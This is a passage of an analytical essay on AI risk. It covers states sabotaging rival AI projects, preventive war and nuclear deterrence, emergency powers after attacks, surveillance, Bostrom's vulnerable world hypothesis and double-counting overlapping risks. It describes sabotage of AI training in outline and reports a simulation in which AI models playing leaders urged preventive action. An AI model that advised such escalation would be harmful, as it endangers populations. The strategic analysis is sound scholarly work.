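Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's AI project threatens a state's survival whether the rival loses control of its AI or keeps control of it. If we assume obedient AI, only the second threat remains, but it is enough for their argument. They predict that states will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that expecting sabotage will discourage states from making such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

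The sabotage could begin with spying. Hackers or bribed insiders might then secretly corrupt the training of a model so that the model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm was meant to damage Iran's nuclear programme. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors think missiles are probably unnecessary, because the quieter methods are fairly easy to use and hard to defend against. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

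In the worked example, successful sabotage keeps Estia's chance of winning at 60%, so it no longer needs to go to war. Spoiling a training run kills nobody and isn't war in the sense used here, but bombing a data centre could easily start one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make clear in advance which actions they would respond to and how, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections that can tell whether a data centre is being used for a bid for dominance or for ordinary AI services.

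Sabotage could replace war or cause it, depending on how reliably it works and how the victim reacts. Nobody has tested either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. If the attacks failed, the attacker would have to either accept the rival's lead or do something more violent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* opposes any use of threats of attack to keep the peace, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

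In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. If Estia prepared in this way, its chance of winning after Norland's advance might rise from 20% to 40%, which would make a deal possible at any speed. But a well-protected AI industry is also harder to sabotage, so a country that follows this advice weakens the threat of mutual sabotage and gives its rivals less assurance that they could stop it.

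### Have states fought such wars?

Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars before. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND cites Japan in 1941 as a case where strategic desperation led a state into a disastrous war. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they were about to lose the AI race decisively.

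The closest comparison is probably the spread of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, and the United States attacked neither. These examples show that serious people consider preventive attacks when a rival is about to gain a terrible weapon, but that governments may decide against them.

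One could reply that a monopoly on superintelligence would be more frightening than China's bomb because it would leave every other state helpless. The bomb made China safer without putting the United States at its mercy. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on a kind of advantage that no state has ever had, so there is little historical evidence of how leaders would react to it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a rising power and a declining one, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. However, one of the scenarios had explicitly told the model that its opportunity might not come again, so we would expect the model to say the same. The experiment is better evidence of the advice leaders might get from AI than of what governments would do.

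Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent one from forming, so the country that starts the war may be the one that is ahead.

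The worked example suggests a reason: a country that already gets nearly everything is hard to compensate early, because there is little left to give it. Suppose Norland already has the AI and has a 90% chance of winning a war now, but only a 50% chance once Estia catches up. The shift is 40 percentage points, as before, and each side would still lose 10% by fighting. War now is worth 80% to Norland, and Estia will later concede at most 60%. Peace requires *w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.8, so *w* must be at least 50%, compared with 29% when Estia was the declining country.

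### Would nuclear weapons keep the peace?

Fearon, who did much to explain why a declining state might fight, doubts that AI will give nuclear powers much reason to do so. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he notes that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. If nuclear weapons can protect a small, poor country from the strongest one, they can also protect whichever of China and the United States loses the AI race.

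AI would change this only if it let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one of them from reaching it. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A rival facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into the shielded country and hide them there in advance.

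Nuclear weapons also make a preventive attack extremely dangerous. In the worked example, raising each side's losses from war from 10% to 20% removed the reason to fight, and both sides could lose far more in a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

Peace is harder to keep if Estia believes that Norland's AI will make Estia's nuclear weapons useless. War would be very destructive today but might do Norland almost no harm later. Suppose each side would lose 20% by fighting now, and that after the advance Norland would be certain to win without losses. Norland would then have no reason to concede anything, and peace would require *w* to be at least 40%. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think that a state in Estia's position could accept the risk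 of nuclear war in order to survive. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States ran such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis.

Fearon may well be right that AI can't disarm a nuclear power. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief about a rival's AI could be as dangerous as a true one. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if a leader believes it has become easier. He worries more about a crisis over something else, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Such a crisis could arise over Taiwan, whose status is disputed and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

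### Can anyone see the shift coming?

A state won't fight over an advance it doesn't notice or doesn't believe in. AI is much harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects China to follow American progress closely, because American AI projects probably aren't secure enough to keep spies out. But it adds that more of the influential people in China seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

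China might also be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first. Mueller suggests that it could copy their work and use it more effectively, in which case an attack would destroy the research China hoped to steal.

Secrecy about AI lowers the risk of war in some cases and raises it in others, and I don't think anyone knows which effect is larger. A country that can't see its rival's progress may miss a real advance that might have frightened it into attacking, but it may also fear an advance that hasn't happened. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far the others have got.

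### Promises that a rival could believe

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince its adversaries that it won't use AI to destroy them as independent states, even if it becomes able to. A simple way is to promise this in public, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. This may work for ordinary promises, but if AI made the United States dominant, it might care much less about its reputation, since nobody could punish it. American voters might not mind either, if breaking the promise seemed to benefit them.

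A second difficulty is that a country's intentions can change. The president who makes the promise may mean it, but a later president may not, and even the first may find overwhelming power more tempting once it is within reach.

Making the attack impossible, or at least very difficult, would be more convincing. One of their suggestions is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. If the AI is obedient, however, it obeys whoever controls those rules, so foreigners can trust it no more than they trust those people. Estia would have to believe that no Norlander could quietly change the rules, which requires some way for outsiders to check.

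The task is easier if the adversary doubts that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would want to abuse it. Patell and Guest think all three doubts are realistic. The United States then only has to make its adversary somewhat more confident, enough for it to prefer waiting to war. If the adversary expects to catch up, the United States might not have to maintain that confidence forever.

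American politicians often do the opposite. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When a country keeps announcing how much it will gain from winning, its rival has good reason to fear losing. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

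### A concentration of power that never comes

Suppose Estia doesn't know whether Norland's advance will succeed. If it fails, the balance of power stays as it is, and Norland will concede up to 70%. Let *q* be the probability that Estia gives to success, and let *w* be 10%. Estia keeps the peace only if

0.1 + 0.9 × [0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)] ≥ 0.5

which means that *q* can be at most about 64%. If Estia thinks success is likelier than that, it attacks.

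| Real chance that the advance succeeds | Chance that Estia believes | What Estia does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Attacks |
| 20% | 80% | Attacks |
| 80% | 20% | Waits, and probably faces a dominant Norland |
| 20% | 20% | Waits, and probably keeps its position |

The real chance makes no difference to Estia's decision. If Norland's parliament secretly limits the AI programme and cuts the real chance from 80% to 20%, it makes a concentration of power much less likely without reducing the risk of war. If it also let Estian inspectors confirm the limits, it might prevent both. Someone who works on power concentration in the hope of preventing war should therefore care a great deal about what foreigners can verify.

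This creates a problem for anyone who sorts catastrophes into categories, because it doesn't fit our description of a causal link as one event bringing about another. Estia attacks because it believes Norland may concentrate power beyond its borders. At the time of the attack, Norland hasn't yet done so, and perhaps it never would have. If Estia wins, the feared event won't happen.

If fear of power concentration started a terrible war but no one concentrated power, an analyst who counted only what happened would record only the war. Across many such cases, war would look like the main danger and power concentration would look rare, even though fear of it had started every war. Classifying these wars under power concentration would also mislead, because a measure that lowered the real risk of it would not prevent any of them unless people abroad noticed.

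It seems best to classify such a case as war and record the fear as its cause. Work that makes dominance less likely in a way rivals can see, and work that corrects a rival's false beliefs, could then both count as preventing the war. Only the first also reduces the risk of power concentration.

### How war and rivalry concentrate power

Rivalry can also concentrate power, because a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to bring AI development under central control, even if no war ever comes. In 80,000 Hours' story about Apex AI, the council belongs to such a programme, Project Fortress. Apex therefore only has to gain influence over an existing central authority instead of building one itself.

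In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both assumptions are true, a race also makes war between great powers more likely, because the rival has a strong reason to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman add that the race would put liberal democracy at risk.

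A government that hides its most powerful AI from foreign spies will probably also hide it from most of its own legislature, courts and newspapers. The few people who know what the system can do then decide how to use it. The secrecy may also frighten a rival, which can no longer tell a modest programme from a bid for dominance and may centralise its own AI in response. Each government can then cite the other as a reason to tighten its control.

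War gives leaders even stronger reasons to concentrate power than fear of a rival does, much as a terrorist attack can give them grounds for emergency powers. But wartime powers don't always last. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945. When it held one, voters removed Winston Churchill, who had just led them to victory, and he accepted the result. A wartime leader with an obedient AI-run army and police force would need far fewer people's cooperation to stay in office after losing an election.

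Victory could also concentrate power internationally. Rendall and colleagues describe how a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present system, in which no state stands above the others, with one in which it does. A state that went to war to preserve an AI monopoly would be seeking the same result. A nuclear war might instead leave both sides too damaged to dominate anyone.

A country could dominate the world without concentrating power in 80,000 Hours' sense, which requires rule by a handful of people. If Norland defeated Estia but Norland's parliament could still dismiss the president, millions of Norlanders would share control over everyone else, which could be very bad for the Estians. For a handful of people to rule, they would have to escape control at home as well as defeat every rival abroad, and a long war fought with secret AI could help them do both.

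## Attacks as grounds for centralising power

A foreign rival can frighten a government into centralising power, and so can a few terrorists, as the cult in Norland did. Amodei thinks AI-driven terrorism could kill millions, but he also fears that an overreaction to it could lead to an "autocratic surveillance state". In that case, misuse by a small private group would lead to a government's seizure of power.

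### From an attack to a lasting loss of checks

Several things have to go wrong before an attack ends a country's freedom. Somebody attacks, or credibly threatens to. The government takes emergency powers, keeps them after the danger has passed, and uses them against its opponents. Finally, the courts, legislature and press permanently lose their ability to restrain the government. People can stop this process at any step.

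The best way to keep an attack from becoming grounds for centralising power is to prevent it, and some ways of preventing attacks give nobody much power. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 firms that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. A law that made these firms screen their orders would hinder terrorists without letting the government watch anyone who isn't buying DNA.

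After an attack, most governments can legally declare a state of emergency. About 90% of constitutions provide for one, according to *State of Emergency* (2024). *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that more terrorist incidents made a declaration more likely. Governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that governments use emergency provisions more often when doing so is politically easy. A constitution can discourage them by making it harder, for example by requiring a vote in parliament.

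Emergency powers often outlast the emergency, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* warns. In March 2020, the Hungarian parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely because of Covid-19. An expiry date helps because the government then needs a majority to keep its powers. Without an expiry date, its opponents need a majority to remove them. In *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* (2018), the law professor Aziz Huq explains why removal is hard. Where many people can block a new law, passing one may take a shock such as an attack. Repealing the law later needs just as much agreement, but there is usually no shock to produce it. Security agencies that benefit from the law will also defend it.

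Turkey's government used emergency powers against its opponents after President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency following a failed military coup in 2016. It jailed more than 40,000 people whom it accused of plotting, fired more than 140,000 and shut down 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Independent judges might have stopped some of this, but Huq reports that the government also purged or detained 2,745 judges.

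Constitutional guarantees are a weaker protection than one might hope. As of 2014, 22 of 83 countries explicitly allowed censorship during an emergency (Eskildsen and Bjørnskov 2022, *Does Freedom of Expression Cause Less Terrorism?*). *Is Constitutionalized Media Freedom only Window Dressing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2021) found that neither explicit protections for the media nor guarantees of judicial independence reduced the limits that governments put on the press after attacks.

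A government that has abused its powers can still lose the next election. It escapes checks lastingly if it changes the rules so that it can't lose, or if nobody is left who could make it leave. In Turkey, Erdoğan won a 2017 referendum that greatly increased the president's authority.

Obedient AI would make some of these steps more likely, because it doesn't refuse orders or talk to journalists. Small increases in the chances of several steps can together make the whole sequence much more likely, as these invented figures show. Each step's chance assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

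| Step after an attack | With human staff | With obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| The government declares an emergency | 50% | 50% |
| It keeps its powers after the danger has passed | 40% | 60% |
| It uses them against its opponents | 40% | 60% |
| It permanently escapes its checks | 25% | 50% |
| All four happen | 2% | 9% |

No single step becomes more than twice as likely, but the whole chain becomes four and a half times as likely. Anyone trying to stop the chain could halve its likelihood by halving the likelihood of any one step.

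### How often emergencies damage democracy

The best-known estimate comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), gave 59%.

Lührmann and Rooney described the earlier version's method in an article for Good Authority. They used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They then compared these cases with records of declared emergencies, accounting for other influences such as economic development and inequality. Where a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy went on to collapse 86% of the time.

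Democracies can still be unlikely to erode during an emergency, because the 75% increase is relative. If the normal chance of erosion in a given year were 2%, it would rise to 3.5%. Many of the emergencies behind these figures also had nothing to do with terrorism. In the Philippines in 2001, for example, the president declared an emergency after protests over the arrest of her predecessor.

A leader who is already dismantling democracy may also be more likely to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's earlier paper compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) similarly found that countries where democracy was already declining were more likely to formally suspend some of their duties under human rights treaties. But the formal suspension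 then had a mitigating effect, so it may be safer for a government to declare an emergency openly than to act without declaring one.

Bjørnskov and Voigt studied 79 countries and found that states of emergency generally led to substantially more repression, and that countries already under one were more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks. Emergency powers may not prevent attacks, or governments may declare emergencies when they expect more of them. If the powers don't work, each new attack still gives the government a reason to extend them.

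In a later paper, *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2025), they concluded that governments respond to the attacks themselves, and that neither counterterrorism laws nor constitutional limits make much difference to the response. This is hard to reconcile with their study of the Muslim world, where governments increased repression more after attacks if the constitution gave them more discretion. Preventing a terrible attack therefore looks safer than relying on a well-drafted constitution to contain the reaction.

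Huq worries more about two slower routes to centralised power than about formal emergencies. First, governments may give security agencies new powers, or remove the need for a judge's approval, and a later leader may abuse the change. Second, terrorism may help populists, by which he means leaders who claim that they alone represent the true people and that opposition is illegitimate. He cites research finding that media coverage of major attacks increased hostility to immigrants even in countries that had not been attacked. A virus released in one country could therefore help an aspiring autocrat in another, without anyone declaring an emergency.

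### American surveillance after September 2001

The United States took the first of Huq's slower routes after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions had expiry dates, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. President George W. Bush also secretly ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications without court warrants. The *New York Times* revealed this in December 2005, and Congress authorised much of the collection in 2008. Huq notes that most of the new surveillance measures eventually became law despite the initial controversy.

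Congress later reversed part of this. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked evidence that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorised the collection, and Congress banned it the next month. In 2019 the NSA ended the narrower programme that had replaced it. But in 2012, 2018 and 2024 Congress renewed the power it had granted in 2008 to collect foreigners' messages, including those to Americans, without individual warrants.

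In this case, the government kept its new powers for a long time but remained subject to elections and the courts. Voters gave the presidency to the other party in 2008, and judges ruled against the government. Huq says he can't show that anyone has used these powers to subvert American democracy. Still, the bulk collection of phone records lasted almost fourteen years, and the public debate that ended it began with a leak by one contractor. If obedient AI had run the programme, there might have been nobody to leak it.

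### Would the government have done it anyway?

An attack may cause a government to centralise power or merely give it an excuse to do so. Bjørnskov and Voigt distinguish between a government that accepts a loss of liberty as a "lesser evil" and one for which the loss is the main goal. Both kinds will talk about safety, so asking what a government would have done without the attack is a better way to tell them apart than looking at its speeches.

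Consider three invented leaders.

| Leader | Chance of seizing power after an attack | Chance without an attack | Reduction from preventing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 20% | 2% | 18 percentage points |
| Opportunistic | 60% | 20% | 40 percentage points |
| Determined | 90% | 85% | 5 percentage points |

Preventing the attack matters most when the leader is an opportunist, who wants more power but needs an occasion to take it. It does little to stop the determined leader, who is the most dangerous of the three.

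On February 27, 1933, the German parliament building burned down, and the next day President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending key articles of the constitution. Huq argues that the scale of the crackdown reflected the Nazis' existing plan to suppress all opposition, not the size of the threat. Historians still disagree about whether a young Dutch leftist or the Nazis themselves set the fire. If the Nazis did, they staged the attack as part of their plan to seize power. Obedient AI could make such staged attacks easier, because the organisers would need fewer accomplices who might talk.

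Huq is also unsure how much the failed coup contributed to Turkey's democratic decline, since Erdoğan had already purged some of his opponents. He suspects that leaders who use terrorist attacks as an excuse to end political competition would eventually have turned against democracy anyway. The timing still matters a great deal, because a leader who has to wait two years for an excuse may lose an election in the meantime.

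American surveillance is harder to classify. Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson, two law professors whom Huq discusses, attribute its growth mainly to better technology for collecting and storing data, and much of it might therefore have happened without the September 11 attacks. Huq replies that decisions made after the attacks shaped which powers the government got and how it used them.

He gives an example from a later dispute, in which American law enforcement agencies sought access to encrypted phones and messages and failed to get it. A senior intelligence lawyer then privately advised colleagues to wait for a terrorist attack or crime in which encryption had clearly hindered investigators. If such an attack led Congress to grant the access, it would be a pretext, because the agencies already wanted the power, but also a cause, because they couldn't get it without the attack.

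### Does a free decision break the chain?

Even if Norland's president would not have cancelled the election without the cult's attack, it would sound odd to say that the cult ended Norland's democracy, because the president chose to end it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained this intuition by arguing that a later act usually breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed.

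In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some ferns. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it.

An act is not fully free in their sense when danger or duty leaves a person little choice. If the president closes the airports to stop the virus, the lost trade is part of the harm the cult did, like the fire that the breeze spread. If she cancels the election, she acts freely, like someone who pours petrol on the fire, and the resulting harm is her doing rather than the cult's.

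The table compares their rule with the simpler question of whether the harm would have happened without the attack.

| What the president does | Category under Hart and Honoré's rule | Category if we ask what would have happened without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the airports to stop the virus | Misuse | Misuse |
| Cancels the election, which she had never planned to do | Power concentration | Misuse |
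| Cancels the election, as she had planned for years | Power concentration | Power concentration |

The end of Norland's democracy moves from misuse to power concentration in the middle row, although the facts are the same under both rules. (Strictly, cancelling one country's election is only a power grab.)

Hart and Honoré also recognised that people can be responsible for giving someone else an opportunity to do harm. In an English case from 1948, a decorator left his client's house unlocked when he went out, and a thief stole her jewellery. The court made the decorator pay, although the thief had acted freely. By the same reasoning, a legislature that grants emergency powers without an expiry date may share responsibility for what a president does with them.

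Hart and Honoré's rule suits a court, which has to decide whom to hold responsible. A charity has to decide what to prevent, and it could have saved Norland's election either by stopping the cult or by strengthening the institutions that might have restrained the president. A charity that followed the rule would give work on bioterrorism no credit for protecting democracy. If it asked only what would have happened without the attack, it might overlook the president's role.

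### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Centralising power after an attack could be an overreaction or a pretext, but it could also be necessary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019). He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The secret would soon have spread, and many cities would have been destroyed by extortionists, fanatics and people who wanted to see what would happen. We were lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make, and he thinks we may not be so lucky with every later invention.

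Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world has sufficiently left this condition. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

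If a cheap weapon could destroy a city, threats of punishment wouldn't be enough to prevent attacks. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. To survive, states would have to catch almost all of them before they acted.

His example of what this could involve is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Obedient AI could also replace the human officers, which would make the system cheaper but easier to abuse.

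Surveillance at home would not stop states from attacking one another, and Bostrom notes that it might make wars between them worse. He thinks preventing such attacks would require global governance strong enough to enforce cooperation.

None of this strictly requires power concentration. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to prevent acts that nearly everybody condemns. He suggests a surveillance system that nobody could use without the permission of several independent parties. But he also admits that a single superpower able to impose safety on everyone else would be enough under his hypothesis. The measures that prevent the worst misuse could therefore make power concentration much more likely.

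Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also doesn't say whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance would outweigh the drawbacks. He warns that despots could use the surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show a better way. Even a system that nobody has switched on yet carries a risk, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

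He also thinks waiting for an emergency is risky, because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, while a good surveillance system would take years to build. A well-intentioned project started in calm times might even lower the risk of totalitarianism, if a government would otherwise rush through a worse project in a crisis. That is a reasonable point, since governments often keep what they build in a crisis.

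*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that not many people want to destroy civilisation. Amodei writes that many disturbed people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI to guide them, though he considers this weak protection.

Bostrom's reply is that having fewer such people would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving their number might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. A simple case shows why. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 1,000, with 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 equally likely. Civilisation is then doomed. If only 500 people are willing, it survives only when the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has a probability of

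log₁₀(2) ÷ 3 ≈ 10%.

If the uncertainty covered six such tenfold ranges instead of three, the probability would be about 5%. The calculation holds only if we know almost nothing about how destructive the new weapon would be. If we knew it would take about 700 attackers, halving their number would save us.

The forum post also questions the assumption that technology will keep developing. Bostrom considers a general halt unrealistic, but supports avoiding particularly dangerous research and developing protective technologies first. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too much on governance.

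Even if Bostrom is right about the danger, his remedy could be worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cheap weapon will destroy civilisation, and that worldwide surveillance would certainly prevent this. If the surveillance had a 20% chance of producing a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and we considered dictatorship as bad as destruction, we would be better off without the surveillance. Nobody knows either number, so it makes sense to look first for precautions that reduce the risk of an attack without creating much risk of dictatorship. Bostrom himself suggests background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA for everyone else rather than letting anybody buy a machine that makes it.

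### Keeping dangerous capabilities for selected users

AI developers have begun to restrict access in a similar way. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking capabilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen access later.

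It seems a stretch to call this concentration of power. Many countries license explosives and dangerous drugs, and people don't usually describe that as concentrating power in the licence holders. Ordinary users can do almost everything else with the model, OpenAI has strong competitors, and courts and governments can still overrule it. This falls far short of what 80,000 Hours means by power concentration. Releasing everything to everyone would spread the capability more evenly, but it would also reach people who want to shut down hospitals.

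On the other hand, a private company that nobody elected decides who can use one of the most powerful hacking tools in the world. It also keeps the full model for itself, and exclusive access to better AI is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. The same worry arose over nuclear weapons. Bostrom quotes Howard Morland, who published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in an American magazine in 1979. Morland objected to the power of a few designated "experts" to declare some topics off-limits, because he thought it let the nuclear establishment avoid scrutiny.

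How much power a restriction gives to the selected users depends on the capability. A company that blocks instructions for making biological viruses gains little power by keeping them to itself, because a virus is a poor tool for governing people. Exclusive access to hacking capabilities would give it more power. Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and use that access to read and understand all electronic communications. If only one group had this ability, it could find the weaknesses that defenders need to fix, but it could also spy on legislators, judges and rivals.

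The present limits on Astra probably don't concentrate power in a way that should worry us much, whatever their effect on total risk. They would if OpenAI's lead grew so large that nobody could match the restricted capabilities, and if outsiders couldn't see who was using them or for what. Publishing the rules for choosing users and letting independent auditors inspect how those users use the model would make abuse harder without handing the tools to criminals. The audits should also cover the company's own staff. Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly commit not to let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

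## How one catastrophe gets counted several times

Suppose that before the disaster in Norland, one analyst had estimated the risk of a catastrophe from misuse, another from power concentration and a third from war. If each had counted every possible disaster in which their category played a part, anyone who added up the three estimates would have counted Norland's disaster three times.

### Adding risks that overlap

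If 30% of the households in a town have a dog, 20% have a cat and 10% have both, then 30 + 20 − 10 = 40% have at least one of the two. Adding only 30 and 20 gives 50%, which is too high because it counts the households with both twice.

The general rule is called inclusion–exclusion. For three categories, we add the chances of a catastrophe that involves each one, subtract the chances of a catastrophe that involves each pair, and add back the chance of a catastrophe that involves all three. If M, C and W stand for a catastrophe that involves misuse, concentration and war, then

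P(M or C or W) = P(M) + P(C) + P(W) − P(M and C) − P(M and W) − P(C and W) + P(M and C and W).

The last term adds back stories like Norland's, which fall into all three categories. Adding the single categories counts such a story three times, and subtracting the pairs removes it three times, so without the last term it would be missing from the total.

Misuse, power concentration and war are probably correlated, since each can help to bring about another. If they were unrelated, their overlap would hardly matter. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). If two unrelated disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance that both happen is only 1 in 10,000.

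### Five paths to a catastrophe

Few people have estimated probabilities for chains of this kind. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps by which six kinds of AI risk could lead to harm, but assigns no probabilities. The figures below are therefore invented.

A catastrophe here is any event that kills at least 100 million people or gives a small group lasting, largely unchecked power over everyone else. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen in five ways over the next fifty years, and that at most one of them will occur.

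| Path | Chance | Categories involved |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone: terrorists kill more than 100 million people | 2% | Misuse |
| Attack, then dictatorship: a smaller attack gives a government grounds for emergency rule, and its leaders end up ruling everyone | 4% | Misuse, concentration |
| Direct power grab: a group seizes power without needing an attack as an excuse, and ends up ruling everyone | 2% | Concentration |
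| Fear, then war: a state attacks a rival because it expects the rival to become too powerful | 3% | Concentration (feared), war |
| Other war: a war starts for some other reason | 1% | War |
| Total | 12% | |

The smaller attack isn't a catastrophe by itself, because it kills too few people. It matters because of what the government does next.

An analyst could count each path under every category that appears in it, or use a rule that puts each path in only one category. Two natural rules are to sort paths by their first cause or by their final harm.

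| Way of counting | Misuse | Concentration | War | Sum | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every path | 6% | 9% | 4% | 19% | Concentration, misuse, war |
| First cause | 6% | 5% | 1% | 12% | Misuse, concentration, war |
| Final harm | 2% | 6% | 4% | 12% | Concentration, war, misuse |

All of these figures describe the same world accurately, but misuse ranks first if we sort by first cause and last if we sort by final harm. One newspaper could correctly report that misuse is behind half of all the risk, and another that it is behind a sixth.

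The top row adds up to 19% because it counts two of the paths twice. Inclusion–exclusion corrects this:

6 + 9 + 4 − 4 − 3 = 12.

The 4% is the chance of an attack that leads to dictatorship, and the 3% is the chance of a war that starts from fear. If misuse and power concentration were unrelated, with chances of 6% and 9%, they would coincide only about 0.5% of the time instead of 4%.

No path in the model involves all three categories. Suppose that a quarter of the dictatorships that follow an attack also provoke a war, as in Norland. The figure for war then rises from 4% to 5%. Misuse and war share 1%, concentration and war share 4%, and all three share 1%. The sum is still 6 + 9 + 5 − 4 − 1 − 4 + 1 = 12%.

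We also have to decide whether to count concentration that someone only fears. If we don't, the war that starts from that fear counts only as war. Sorting by first cause then gives 6% for misuse, 4% for war and 2% for concentration, which moves concentration from second place to last.

### Renaming the power grab

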